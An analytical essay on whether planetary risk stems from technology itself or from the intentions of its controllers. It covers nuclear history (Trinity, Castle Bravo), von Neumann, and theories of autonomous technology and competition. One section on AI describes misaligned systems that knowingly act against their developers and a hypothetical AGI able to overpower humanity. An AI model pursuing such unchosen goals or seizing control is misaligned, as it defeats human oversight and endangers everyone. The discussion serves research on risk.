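# Planetary risk from technological growth itself, and from the intentions of those who control it

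## What it means to blame the technology or its controllers

Planetary risk is the chance of an event that devastates or ends civilization worldwide, including by human extinction. For most of history, only natural events such as asteroid impacts and pandemics could do this. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, date the change to 1945, when the first atomic bomb gave humanity a means of destroying itself. They count climate change, biodiversity loss, biological warfare and artificial intelligence (AI) among the threats people have added since. Writers who agree that these dangers are serious still disagree about their source. Some hold that growing technological power endangers civilization whoever wields it. Others think the danger lies in particular people, states and firms, and in what they intend. The first group will therefore want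 to slow or limit the technology, and the second will want to change who owns it.

Scholars often reserve the term "existential risk" for the worst outcomes, chiefly extinction, and use "global catastrophic risk" for disasters that would be less severe or narrower in reach. Planetary risk covers every existential risk and the gravest of the global catastrophes. The wider term is useful because it includes disasters such as nuclear war, which could wreck civilization without killing everyone. Vold and Harris note that experts give nuclear war a fairly low chance of causing extinction, partly because extinction would have to come indirectly, over years, from uninhabitable land and scarcity. They also warn that events of this kind have no precedent, so nobody can check an estimate of their probability against a record. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a certain chain of events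 could happen at all, and which link in it matters most.

A technology's capability is what it enables its holder to do, regardless of what anyone wants; the word can also mean the technology itself. A controller is a person, firm or state that decides how a technology is built or used. A car has several: the driver, the manufacturer and the ministry that sets the speed limit. Intent is what a controller is trying to bring about, and it comes in degrees. A reader's comment on Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the grades that lawyers use. The grades below plain intent are "oblique intent" (knowing that a harm will follow as a side effect), recklessness (knowing that it might), negligence (failing to know what one should have known) and, lowest, the accident that nobody could have expected. A factory owner who knows that his waste will poison a river, but would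 rather it did not, is not an ordinary villain, but he is hardly innocent either. Much of the argument about technology and its controllers concerns people like him.

The car also illustrates three ways a technology can do harm. The first is misuse, which is harm that a controller intends, as when a driver steers into a crowd on purpose. The second is an accident, in which a system or an operator causes harm by behaving in a way that no controller intended, as when the brakes fail on a hill. The third is structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives of many actors, though none intends the outcome. Exhaust from hundreds of millions of cars warms the climate, even though the engines run as designed and the drivers only want to get to work. Any one driver who stays at home loses a day's pay and makes no measurable difference to the climate. Whittlestone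 gives fossil fuels as a clear example of structural risk, building on the division of AI risks in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019).

These categories overlap. If the brakes failed because the manufacturer cut testing short for fear that a competitor would launch first, the accident has a structural cause. Whittlestone therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk and warns against asking what share of all risk is "structural".

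### Singer's formula

Defence analysts have a shorthand for the relation between capability and intent: threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to what appears to be its source, a paper on disarmament that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958. Singer's version was more careful than the adage:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

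Singer multiplied capability by intent, so if either is zero, the threat is zero. If he had added them, a friendly country with a huge arsenal would still look threatening. Multiplying them matches how governments behave, since French planners do not worry about British warheads. A government with no weapons also poses no threat, however much it hates its neighbours. Singer, writing in the middle of an arms race, was interested in this second case, and he proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations.

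If intent is zero, a thousandfold growth in capability leaves the perceived threat unchanged, but if there is any intent at all, however slight, the same growth multiplies the threat by a thousand. The case for blaming the controllers therefore depends largely on whether anyone can bring intent to zero and keep it there, which the formula cannot settle.

Greenhough reads the end of the Cold War as a case of intent falling to zero, in which the threat vanished with the Soviet Union even though the weapons remained. This credits the formula with too much. Thousands of Soviet warheads outlived the Soviet state, and a missile launched because of a faulty warning would have killed as many people in 1992 as in 1982. The fall of the Soviet Union reduced the threat that Western governments perceived, which is what Singer set out to describe. The probability of a catastrophe also includes faulty warnings,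 laboratory leaks and the warming climate, which Singer's product leaves out because nobody intends them.

Even where hostility is the main worry, the formula relies on estimates, and a government can badly misjudge what its rival wants. Capability can also affect intent, since a country that arms out of fear may look aggressive to its neighbours and make them hostile. Mathematical modellers long studied the two separately, with one tradition tracing the growth of arsenals and a later one the friendship or hostility between nations. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (Saperstein, 1994) treated them together.

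International relations scholars have had much the same debate. Miguel (2013), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, describes how classical realists, the school of Hans Morgenthau, saw a threat wherever one state was much stronger than another. Stephen Walt objected in 1987 that distance, offensive weapons and a reputation for aggression also matter. Kenneth Organski argued that a powerful state satisfied with the existing order has little reason to overturn it, and that world wars begin with states that are both powerful and dissatisfied. John Mearsheimer disagreed, arguing that every great power seeks dominance. If so, it would make little difference which of them held a weapon. Miguel concludes that any account of threat needs both power and ideas, in proportions that depend on the case. That seems right, but it leaves open what the proportions are for the technologies that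 matter most.

### Three claims about technology, and one about people

The technology-centred view is that growing capability creates grave risk even when no controller intends harm. Its defenders often fail to separate three claims that need quite different evidence.

The boldest claim is that a technology can cause catastrophe without ill will or rivalry. On this view, a single laboratory with no competitors and the best of motives could cause one by building something it does not understand well enough. To make this plausible, one has to show that ordinary care would not be enough, and there is a fair case that it would be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that testing and other standard engineering practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. It acknowledges that this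 is partly because "severe" sets such a high bar. An argument from past engineering is also weaker when applied to a machine unlike any that engineers have built before.

A more modest claim is that catastrophe can come from ordinary self-interest and rivalry among controllers who are neither wicked nor stupid. For example, two firms might each prefer to spend another year on safety tests but decide against it because each expects the other to launch first. The main question is whether laws, treaties or trust can change these incentives in time. If they can, the technology is dangerous only under bad institutions.

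The remaining claim involves malice, but very little of it. It holds that as technology grows cheaper and stronger, mass destruction comes within reach of small groups, and among enough people there will always be a few who want it. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a terrible weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the rest. With a thousand holders, the chance that somebody uses it is about 0.1 per cent a year. With a million holders it is about 63 per cent, even though the average person has become no worse. This malicious-few claim fits the technology-centred view badly, since somebody does mean harm, but it belongs there because the capability changes while the malice stays constant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later combined versions of all three claims in his vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019.

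Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a near-disaster at a well-run plant supports the no-fault claim but isn't evidence about terrorism. The remedies also differ: better engineering (or not building the technology), agreements among rivals, and tighter control over who gets access.

The actor-centred view is that the risk depends mainly on who holds the capability and what they intend, so changing the controllers would remove most of it. Its defenders can accept that the bomb is dangerous and still point out that people fear a warhead in one country's hands but not the same warhead in another's, as Walt and Organski would expect. They can add that technology grows because people fund it, choose what it is for and decide to sell it before it is ready. On this account, even the rivalry claim puts too much blame on the technology, because rivals are people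 who have decided to compete. The obvious reply is that knowledge of how to build the weapon tends to outlast good controllers' time in office.

### The substitution test

One way to work through the disagreement is to imagine a scenario with well-meaning controllers in place of the original ones and ask how much of the risk remains. The technology-centred view explains the scenario better if most of the risk remains, and the actor-centred view explains it better if little does. This substitution test is a thought experiment and doesn't produce a number, but it requires both sides to discuss the same case.

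The test also needs a careful definition of "well-meaning". The term must mean only that the new controllers want no harm to come to anyone, including foreigners. If it also meant that they were wiser, better informed or able to read one another's minds, they would avoid almost any disaster, and the test would always favour the actor-centred view.

The result also depends on how many controllers are replaced. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that when people explain harm as misuse or accident, they identify a single agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. In a structural case, changing one agent leaves the risk roughly unchanged. Shah and colleagues include the same idea in their definition of structural harm. But the substitution test replaces every controller at once, so a risk can be structural by their definition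 and still disappear when all the controllers become benevolent.

The operators of reactor 4 at Chernobyl were carrying out a safety test when it exploded in April 1986, and none of them wanted an explosion. Well-meaning replacements with the same training and the same machine would have been in much the same position. Kinder managers might refuse to compromise safety to meet a deadline, which would remove some of the risk of such accidents, but a good part of it would remain.

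An arms race is a less clear case. If only one government becomes benevolent, its rival remains and the race may well continue. If both do, neither wants to conquer the other, but neither can be sure of the other's intentions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that share a goal may still fail to reach it, and why a leader's good intentions cannot bind a successor. The standard illustration is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag together, but any of them may leave to chase a hare, and doubt about the others is reason enough for each to do so. The remaining danger depends partly on the weapons. In Miguel's summary, Jervis thought that states fear one another less when they can tell defensive arms from offensive ones and when defence has the advantage. So replacing both governments removes some of the risk, perhaps most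 of it, and the rest depends on what each side can verify.

A terrorist attack seems easy to blame on the terrorists, since there would be no attack if well-meaning people took their place. This is the strongest case for the actor-centred view, but someone who holds the malicious-few claim can accept it without giving up much, because nobody knows in advance which few among millions to replace. Intent causes the harm, but the only workable remedy may be to keep the weapon from spreading. In many disputes about technology, both sides agree on the cause and disagree about the remedy.

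### Why AI complicates the word "controller"

AI may neither do what its controllers want nor simply break, which are the only two outcomes assumed so far. Researchers call a system aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and misaligned if it pursues other ends. High intelligence does not guarantee alignment. Vold and Harris set out the "orthogonality thesis" that a system's abilities are logically independent of its goals, a premise of the best-known argument for existential risk from AI. A misaligned system could then be very capable and pursue a purpose that none of its owners had chosen.

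Shah and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent (they use "knowingly" very broadly). They distinguish this from mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realizing it. Both are accidents from the controllers' point of view, since no controller intended the harm. But a misaligned system behaves rather like an adversary, which is unusual for an accident.

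The substitution test gives opposite results depending on whether alignment succeeds. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI far better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, and assume that it could overpower humanity if it tried. If it is misaligned, its owners' good intentions offer no protection once they have built it. If it is aligned, those intentions become decisive, because whoever commands the system could take control of everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human deserves trust with that much power. They first call this a dilemma but later describe it as a trade-off that varies with circumstances and needs empirical study. They suspect that many current ways of aligning a system make misuse easier, though some ways might not.

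How terms are defined can determine whether a danger is blamed on the technology or its controllers. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user brings about against the developer's intent. This suits a company deciding how to protect its product, but it leaves out developers who use the system to do harm themselves, whom many actor-centred writers fear. Defining misuse as harm that any controller intends would include them. The definition of an actor matters too. If a misaligned AI counts as one, then giving it better aims would remove the danger, but the actor-centred view is right only because the AI has been relabelled as an actor. If only people, firms and states count as controllers, a system that acts against their wishes is a danger of the technology, and replacing its owners with kinder ones helps only to the extent that the new owners would have declined to build it.

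## 1942 to 1958: the atomic bomb and von Neumann's argument

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to work out whether testing it might kill everyone. Edward Teller raised the problem in 1942, early in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to millions of degrees, hot enough for light atomic nuclei to collide and fuse, which releases more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei are light enough to fuse this way. If the first reactions heated the neighbouring air enough to start others, fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

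The burning can spread only if, at some temperature, the air gains heat faster than it loses it. Fusing nuclei heat the air, while its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that practically every direct hit between two nuclei would cause a reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses would always outweigh the gains. They found it disquieting that the margin shrank as the air got hotter, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to make the margin thin. They still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental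 support.

The conclusion that the first test could not burn the atmosphere has held up. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb releasing 20 million megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), and that the water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it contains. The only real possibility in 1945 was that the physicists had made a mistake in their calculations, and physicists with kinder intentions would have been just as likely to make one with the same equations.

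Their values would have mattered more in deciding how much doubt to tolerate. Inside Science quotes the opinion that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Anyone who firmly held that opinion would have wanted a very good calculation before the test. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a similar worry in March 1946, when the navy was preparing to explode a bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had the imagination to foresee what might happen so far outside past experience. The case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to him.

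Planners faced the same kind of decision again with larger bombs. Before the Mike test of November 1952, the first hydrogen explosion in the megaton range, oceanographers could not rule out that the blast would cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a meeting in Chicago where participants judged the chance too small to justify any major change of plan. The test caused no tsunami. Other researchers checked whether dust from such explosions could cool the whole planet and found no appreciable chance that it would.

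By October 1945, Teller had stopped worrying about physical surprises. He wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that month that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in "human behavior" and not in nature. But in 1954 the physics of a hydrogen bomb did surprise its designers.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a device code-named Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but it released 15, roughly a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The exact cause of the error was still classified in 2014, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also gives, is that the designers greatly underestimated the contribution of the lithium fuel. They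 were counting on an isotope that made up only 40 per cent of the lithium, but the heavier isotope that made up the rest also broke up under bombardment by fast neutrons and supplied extra fuel.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. American forces evacuated more than 230 people over the next few days. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger area. The area was meant to keep spies away from the test and had little to do with radiation. One of the fishermen died in September of a liver ailment that the exposure may have made worse.

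Kunkle and Ristvet dispute both that the scientists misjudged the yield and that this was why the islanders suffered. They cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers, at the request of the test's scientific staff, gave a maximum yield about as large as the one that occurred. The staff's commander, William Ogle, had already told them to keep aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives 6 megatons as the maximum that anyone had predicted, but the message is better evidence. Kunkle and Ristvet add that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because the cloud from a 7-megaton test later that spring rose and spread almost as far. They worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the testers, but their account of the yield prediction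 does not make the testers look good.

The choice of site caused more of the damage. Wellerstein explains that a coral reef shatters into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly, before they have lost much of their radioactivity. The planners knew that exploding a device over deep water would reduce the fallout, which was partly why they put four of the six tests in the series on barges. Bravo stayed on the reef because its elaborate measuring equipment had to stand on land. The Mike test had produced a great deal of fallout, but the wind carried it over the open sea, where hardly anyone was measuring, and many planners believed there had been little.

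Well-meaning people with the same knowledge would also have misjudged the lithium, so to that extent Bravo is a clear case of danger without malice. But before Mike, the testers had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship as a precaution, and doing the same before Bravo would have spared most of the victims. Wellerstein concludes that the disaster was avoidable even with all the uncertainty about yield and weather, and blames "hubris and incompetence". In legal terms, this is negligence or perhaps recklessness. Bravo was nowhere near a planetary catastrophe, but it matters to the wider argument because experts underestimated the power of a new technology by a factor of two and a half, and the same error in a technology with a global reach could be much worse.

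### Von Neumann's argument

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to build these weapons, made the most systematic early case for the technology-centred view in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955. He had advised the weapons programme since the war and now sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of it. He wrote that the world was entering a crisis that neither accidents nor human errors had caused.

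Von Neumann began with the effects of speed. Since the eighteenth century industry had supplied cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications, and each of these improved the others. People mostly used the extra speed to take on bigger jobs in the same time rather than to finish the same jobs sooner, because human reactions and habits set the pace of most work. A merchant with a telegraph, for example, works the same hours as before but can trade with another continent. Businesses, armies and governments therefore came to act over larger and larger areas.

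For a long time, industry could spread into new territory and small political units could merge into bigger ones. Von Neumann considered this spare room a safety factor and thought it was running out, since the Earth has a fixed size. The lack of room had first shown its effects in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, though Russia could, and nuclear weapons could now settle a war before the defender had time to devise a response. He expected existing nations to become as unstable in war as an independent Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

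Von Neumann thought it impossible to ban harmful technologies and keep useful ones, because they are largely the same. Reactors and bombs both depend on nuclear fission, and the knowledge needed to improve a region's climate would also let someone ruin it. The more useful a technique could be, he argued, the more it could also destabilize the world. Governments had already tried to separate secret military science from open science, and the separation lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer. It would also have to cover the whole world, because any country that broke it would gain a military advantage. But an authority that could enforce such a ban (Washington had proposed one for atomic energy in 1946) could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. He also doubted that an industrial civilization would accept such restraint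 before disaster struck.

The point about enforcement seems to prove less than he wanted. Rivals can agree on limited measures without settling their quarrels. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* notes that public anger over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the Cold War continued for decades afterwards. But other countries could detect the banned tests from a distance, and both sides went on developing weapons through underground tests. The treaty shows that rivals can restrict how they use a technology, which is much easier than giving it up.

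Von Neumann's own remedy was modest. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he pointed out that the revulsion after 1918 had failed to prevent another war twenty years later. He relied instead on day-to-day judgment, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", together with new political arrangements that he did not try to design. He asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. He therefore saw technology itself as the source of danger but relied on the people who controlled it for safety, and his main reason for hope was that humanity had come through earlier tests. The remedy is also demanding, because if each of a thousand decisions had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be about 37 per cent. Most mistakes are not fatal, but he argued that the margin for mistakes was shrinking.

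### How a neutral technology can be dangerous

Von Neumann described technology as neutral, "indifferent to all" purposes, and a few paragraphs later called its danger "intrinsic". These descriptions seem contradictory, because if technology serves any purpose equally well, its danger would appear to come from the people who choose the purpose.

However, the two claims are compatible, because a technique is neutral if nothing in it restricts it to good or bad ends, while the danger he had in mind comes from how far its effects reach. Suppose the United States learned to steer hurricanes, a more ambitious version of a possibility he mentioned. The technique would work equally well for rescue and for attack. But a storm steered away from Florida may hit Cuba, and the Cuban government could hardly treat this as an American domestic matter, even if it believed that nobody had meant any harm.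 As the technique became more powerful, each use would affect more people who had no say in it. Neutrality even adds to the danger, because if every technology had a fixed purpose, people could keep only the harmless ones.

Even so, "intrinsic" is too strong a word for the danger von Neumann described. By his own account, the crisis lay in technology's relation to geography and to political organization, and he called the world "underorganized" as well as too small. People cannot enlarge the Earth, but they can reduce the danger by changing how they govern it. Hurricane steering, for example, would be much less dangerous if it were controlled by an authority that answered to both Florida and Cuba.

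Von Neumann's essay therefore supports the claim about rivalry far better than the bolder claim that a lone developer with good motives could cause a catastrophe. Replacing the leaders of 1955 with well-meaning ones would have removed most of the risk of deliberate war. Some danger would have remained, because even leaders who cared about foreigners would have had to decide how warm the world should be, and he warned that it was far from obvious which regions would gain or lose from a change.

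### What happened by 1980

Von Neumann looked ahead as far as 1980 and cautioned that most first guesses about such changes turn out to be wrong, as several of his did. He thought that within a few decades energy might be as free as air, with coal and oil used mainly to make chemicals. By 1980 the world had been through two oil shocks, and reactors supplied less than a tenth of its electricity. He also expected intervention in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine, but governments never got much further than seeding clouds, with doubtful results. He was right that automatic control would spread quickly and that weapons would advance faster than defences, since by 1980 a missile could travel between the superpowers in about half an hour.

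He declined to predict whether there would be a war, and the absence of a nuclear one is weaker evidence against him than it may seem. If the probability of nuclear war had been 2 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for those 25 years. The period's false alarms of nuclear attack make it hard to believe that the risk was zero.

Von Neumann suggested that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, which was probably too high for that date. He mentioned this only to show how sensitive the climate was, then turned to ways people might change it on purpose, such as spreading dark material over ice to melt it. The chemist Charles Keeling began continuous measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide in 1958. People have since warmed the planet by more than one degree Celsius, most of it after 1980,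 and no government intended this as a weapon or as a benefit. The damage comes from the ordinary use of fuels. This makes it a better example of the danger of useful technology than climate warfare, the example he chose, though he already knew of the mechanism.

### A common danger or a dangerous enemy

In July 1955, a month after the essay appeared, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Nine other scientists also signed, including Bridgman, who had objected to the underwater test, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Communist. The signers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and pointed to the contaminated fishermen as evidence of how far the fallout could travel. Most of them admitted having sympathies in the Cold War, but they wrote "Remember your humanity, and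 forget the rest" and asked both sides to put such feelings aside.

The signatories argued that a nuclear war would be disastrous for everyone, whoever started it, so they did not have to believe that the two blocs were equally good or equally bad. They thought an agreement to give up nuclear weapons would ease tension but could not be relied on, since both sides would start making bombs again once war broke out. Von Neumann had a similar view of bans. The signatories hoped to persuade governments to renounce war. Von Neumann found that idea attractive but did not expect such a renunciation to last.

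American military leaders saw the danger differently. When Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear tests after Bravo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against it. In a memorandum of April 1954, published by the National Security Archive, they argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that Moscow could eliminate this lead by breaking or abandoning an agreement. Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb had also driven the American decision in 1950 to speed up work on one, over the objections of scientific advisers who saw no valid military use for it. After the Bravo accident, some officials even suspected the fishermen. The American embassy asked the Japanese government whether they had Communist connections or listened to Communist radio, and the foreign ministry found no such connections.

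The Chiefs' argument deserves more respect than that inquiry does. If one side keeps an agreement and the other breaks it, the honest side can end up worse off, and an appeal to common humanity doesn't help anyone detect cheating. But a Soviet general could have made much the same argument about the United States. To the extent that both sides feared betrayal because neither could see what the other was doing, the danger came from secrecy as well as from Soviet intentions. Like Singer's formula, the Chiefs' reasoning left out harm that nobody intended, including any that their own tests might do.

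In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it did not resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the following month it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The Chiefs had correctly predicted which side would break off first, but they were wrong about the consequences, since the United States resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union and kept its lead in nuclear weapons.

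## 1954 to 2015: theories of technology and accidents that no one intends

Von Neumann relied on the people in charge of technology to make good decisions. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that anyone was in charge of it in *La Technique* (in English, *The Technological Society*), published in 1954, the year before von Neumann's essay. *The Sociology of Technique* (Elwell, 2026) describes Ellul's "technique" as the rational method for reaching an organization's goals as efficiently as current technology and social organization allow. The term covers production lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines.

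Ellul called technique self-augmenting because it grows although hardly anyone decides that it should. One reason is that each solution creates a problem that needs another solution. In England, the flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. The spinning machines of the 1760s then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom followed in the 1780s. Each inventor dealt with an immediate shortage, and none set out to create the factory system. New methods also combine with old ones. Ten methods can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so growth tends to speed up.

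Ellul also thought that efficiency leaves people little choice, because once they have measured two methods and found one better, the matter is settled. This is the weakest part of his argument, because people first have to decide what to measure. A builder can save labour, land or fuel, and he cannot calculate which matters most. People also turn down efficient methods they find repugnant. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, for example, although a market might well shorten the waiting lists. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs, drew on Ellul for his case against industrial society, as Sean Fleming showed in *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021).

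The American political theorist Langdon Winner put the idea in a form that is easier to test. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, his central question was whether certain conditions govern an advanced society "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power". This applies the substitution test to a whole society. Winner thought that such conditions were often decisive. A railway, for example, needs standard time, trained signalmen and a steady supply of fuel, however good the intentions of the person running it.

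Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which, as Mars Hill Audio explains, people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. After the moon landings, the American space agency had rockets, launch sites and thousands of engineers, and it looked for missions that would use them. The people inside a large system have jobs and budgets to protect, and this is enough to keep it growing. Winner did not believe that the machines themselves want anything. He suggested disconnecting parts of such systems for a while to find out what people depend on and what they could do without.

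In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the danger in humanity's power over nature comes less from its failures than from its success. Economic success gives people more goods for less work, which uses more energy and materials. Biological success keeps more children alive, so the economy has more people to supply. None of this requires anyone to intend harm. Weapons are easier to deal with in one respect, because a government can leave a missile in its silo for decades, but people cannot do without food and heating.

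Replacing Jonas's farmers and engineers with well-meaning ones would change little, because most of them meant well already. Better-informed ones might act differently, but the substitution test does not allow for extra knowledge. Jonas proposed giving forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of benefit whenever humanity's survival is at stake. That rule is hard to apply when giving up a technology is also dangerous, as it would be for a country that stopped using artificial fertilizer.

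### Selection by competition

Ellul, Winner and Jonas described societies that go along with technology, but they did not fully explain why a society that dislikes the results can't stop. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. He restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

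Any group is free to ignore a new technology. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to choose between adopting it too and losing customers, land or independence to that group. Eventually, most surviving societies are ones that adopted powerful technologies, whatever their members would have preferred. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door, but Dafoe argues that military and economic competition "forces us through".

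The process requires neither conquest nor a large advantage. Suppose two societies start out equal, but the one that welcomes new technology grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent. After 200 years the first has about seven times the output of the second, and so about 88 per cent of the total, without anyone in either society changing their mind. Leaders can also foresee the danger and copy a rival before they lose to it. Bertram had made a similar argument from Marxist premises in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, arguing that better technology raises a society's chance of surviving but does not guarantee it.

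Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed the country for about 250 years after winning its civil wars around 1600. Japan was mostly at peace under them and had little contact with foreigners. In Dafoe's telling, the shoguns brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships to demand trade. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore and promised to come back with more ships. He returned with them the next year, and the shogunate signed a treaty. By 1868 its opponents had overthrown it, and the new government began learning Western industry and warfare. The Japanese could therefore choose their own way of life only as long as stronger powers left them alone.

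The part of this story about guns is largely a myth. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces it to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and reports that Japanese historians have rejected it since the 1980s. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to drive off animals that damaged their crops. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000, while the warrior class had only 200. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, and production fell steeply, but Japan was at peace and needed few new guns.

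This correction refutes Dafoe's claim that a society deliberately gave up a useful weapon and forgot how to make it, but it leaves the rest of his argument intact and perhaps strengthens it. Without an enemy, the Japanese treated guns mainly as farm tools and had little reason to improve them. They came to see guns as weapons again from the 1840s, when they began to fear disorder at home, and they modernized their forces after Perry showed how far behind they were. This is what we would expect if competition drives the adoption of weapons. The sea around Japan also helped it hold out for so long. As Dafoe's interviewer pointed out, a kingdom on the Asian steppe would not have had that protection.

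*Technological Change and the International System* covers the adoption of technologies over two hundred years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated, and governments promoted adoption partly out of concern about rivals. This is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but weaker evidence that a society which refuses a technology will lose its independence, since a slow adopter may only become poorer than its neighbours.

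If every ruler in 1853 had wished foreigners well, Perry would not have threatened anyone, and Japan could have gone on as before for much longer. The military part of Dafoe's mechanism therefore depends on ill will, or at least on fear of it. The economic part does not, because a weaver who buys a power loom may ruin the hand weavers in the next village without wishing them any harm. So good intentions among those who control technology would remove only part of the pressure.

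### The technosphere

Peter Haff, an American geologist, extended the idea of autonomous technology to the whole planet. His "technosphere" is the worldwide network of people and their artefacts, including roads, power grids, banks and governments. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) argued that large-scale technology has "quasi-autonomous dynamics", which he summed up in six rules. According to these rules, most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems, and nobody can control a system that is capable of more kinds of behaviour than they are. Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running, and it must provide conditions in which most of them can live and work.

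The last rule explains why the technosphere would be so hard to stop. A city of ten million people depends on lorries, refrigeration and electronic payments for its food, so switching the technosphere off would itself be a catastrophe. Keeping it running may also be dangerous. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) describes a dilemma in which people need new knowledge to improve their lives, but finding and applying it takes ever more energy. In *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, Ribeiro Mendes (2021) asks whether such a system threatens human survival.

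Haff's rules are about scale, and they are weaker evidence about danger than they may seem. A system that depends on workers has some tendency to keep them alive, but this would not protect them if selection among AI systems ended its need for human labour. Dependence also doesn't guarantee safety, since mine owners need miners and mines have not always been safe. Haff wrote that "most" people lack influence, so a minister or the head of a large firm could still have a good deal of it. An essay at Gaian Systems objects that Haff champions the interests of the technosphere as an autonomous force, when people could at least conceive of a humane technosphere and might even achieve it.

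### The case against autonomous technology

The philosopher Joseph Pitt thinks that blaming technology lets people off too easily. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he defends the thesis that technical objects do not contain values. He asks where in the object anyone could find them. Winner had made a famous example of Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York and allegedly built bridges over his parkways too low for buses, so that poor and Black people could not reach the beach. Someone who inspects such a bridge will find stone, steel and a certain clearance. To find racism, they would have to look into what Moses said and did. (The sociologist Bernward Joerges later argued that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, so the height of the bridges mattered little.)

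Pitt also asks whose values an object is supposed to contain. Designers, managers, regulators and customers all influence what a car is like, and they want different things from it. Saying that the car "embodies values" may then mean only that people with values made it and drive it. If so, anyone who wants to know why cars pollute should ask which people made which decisions, and when.

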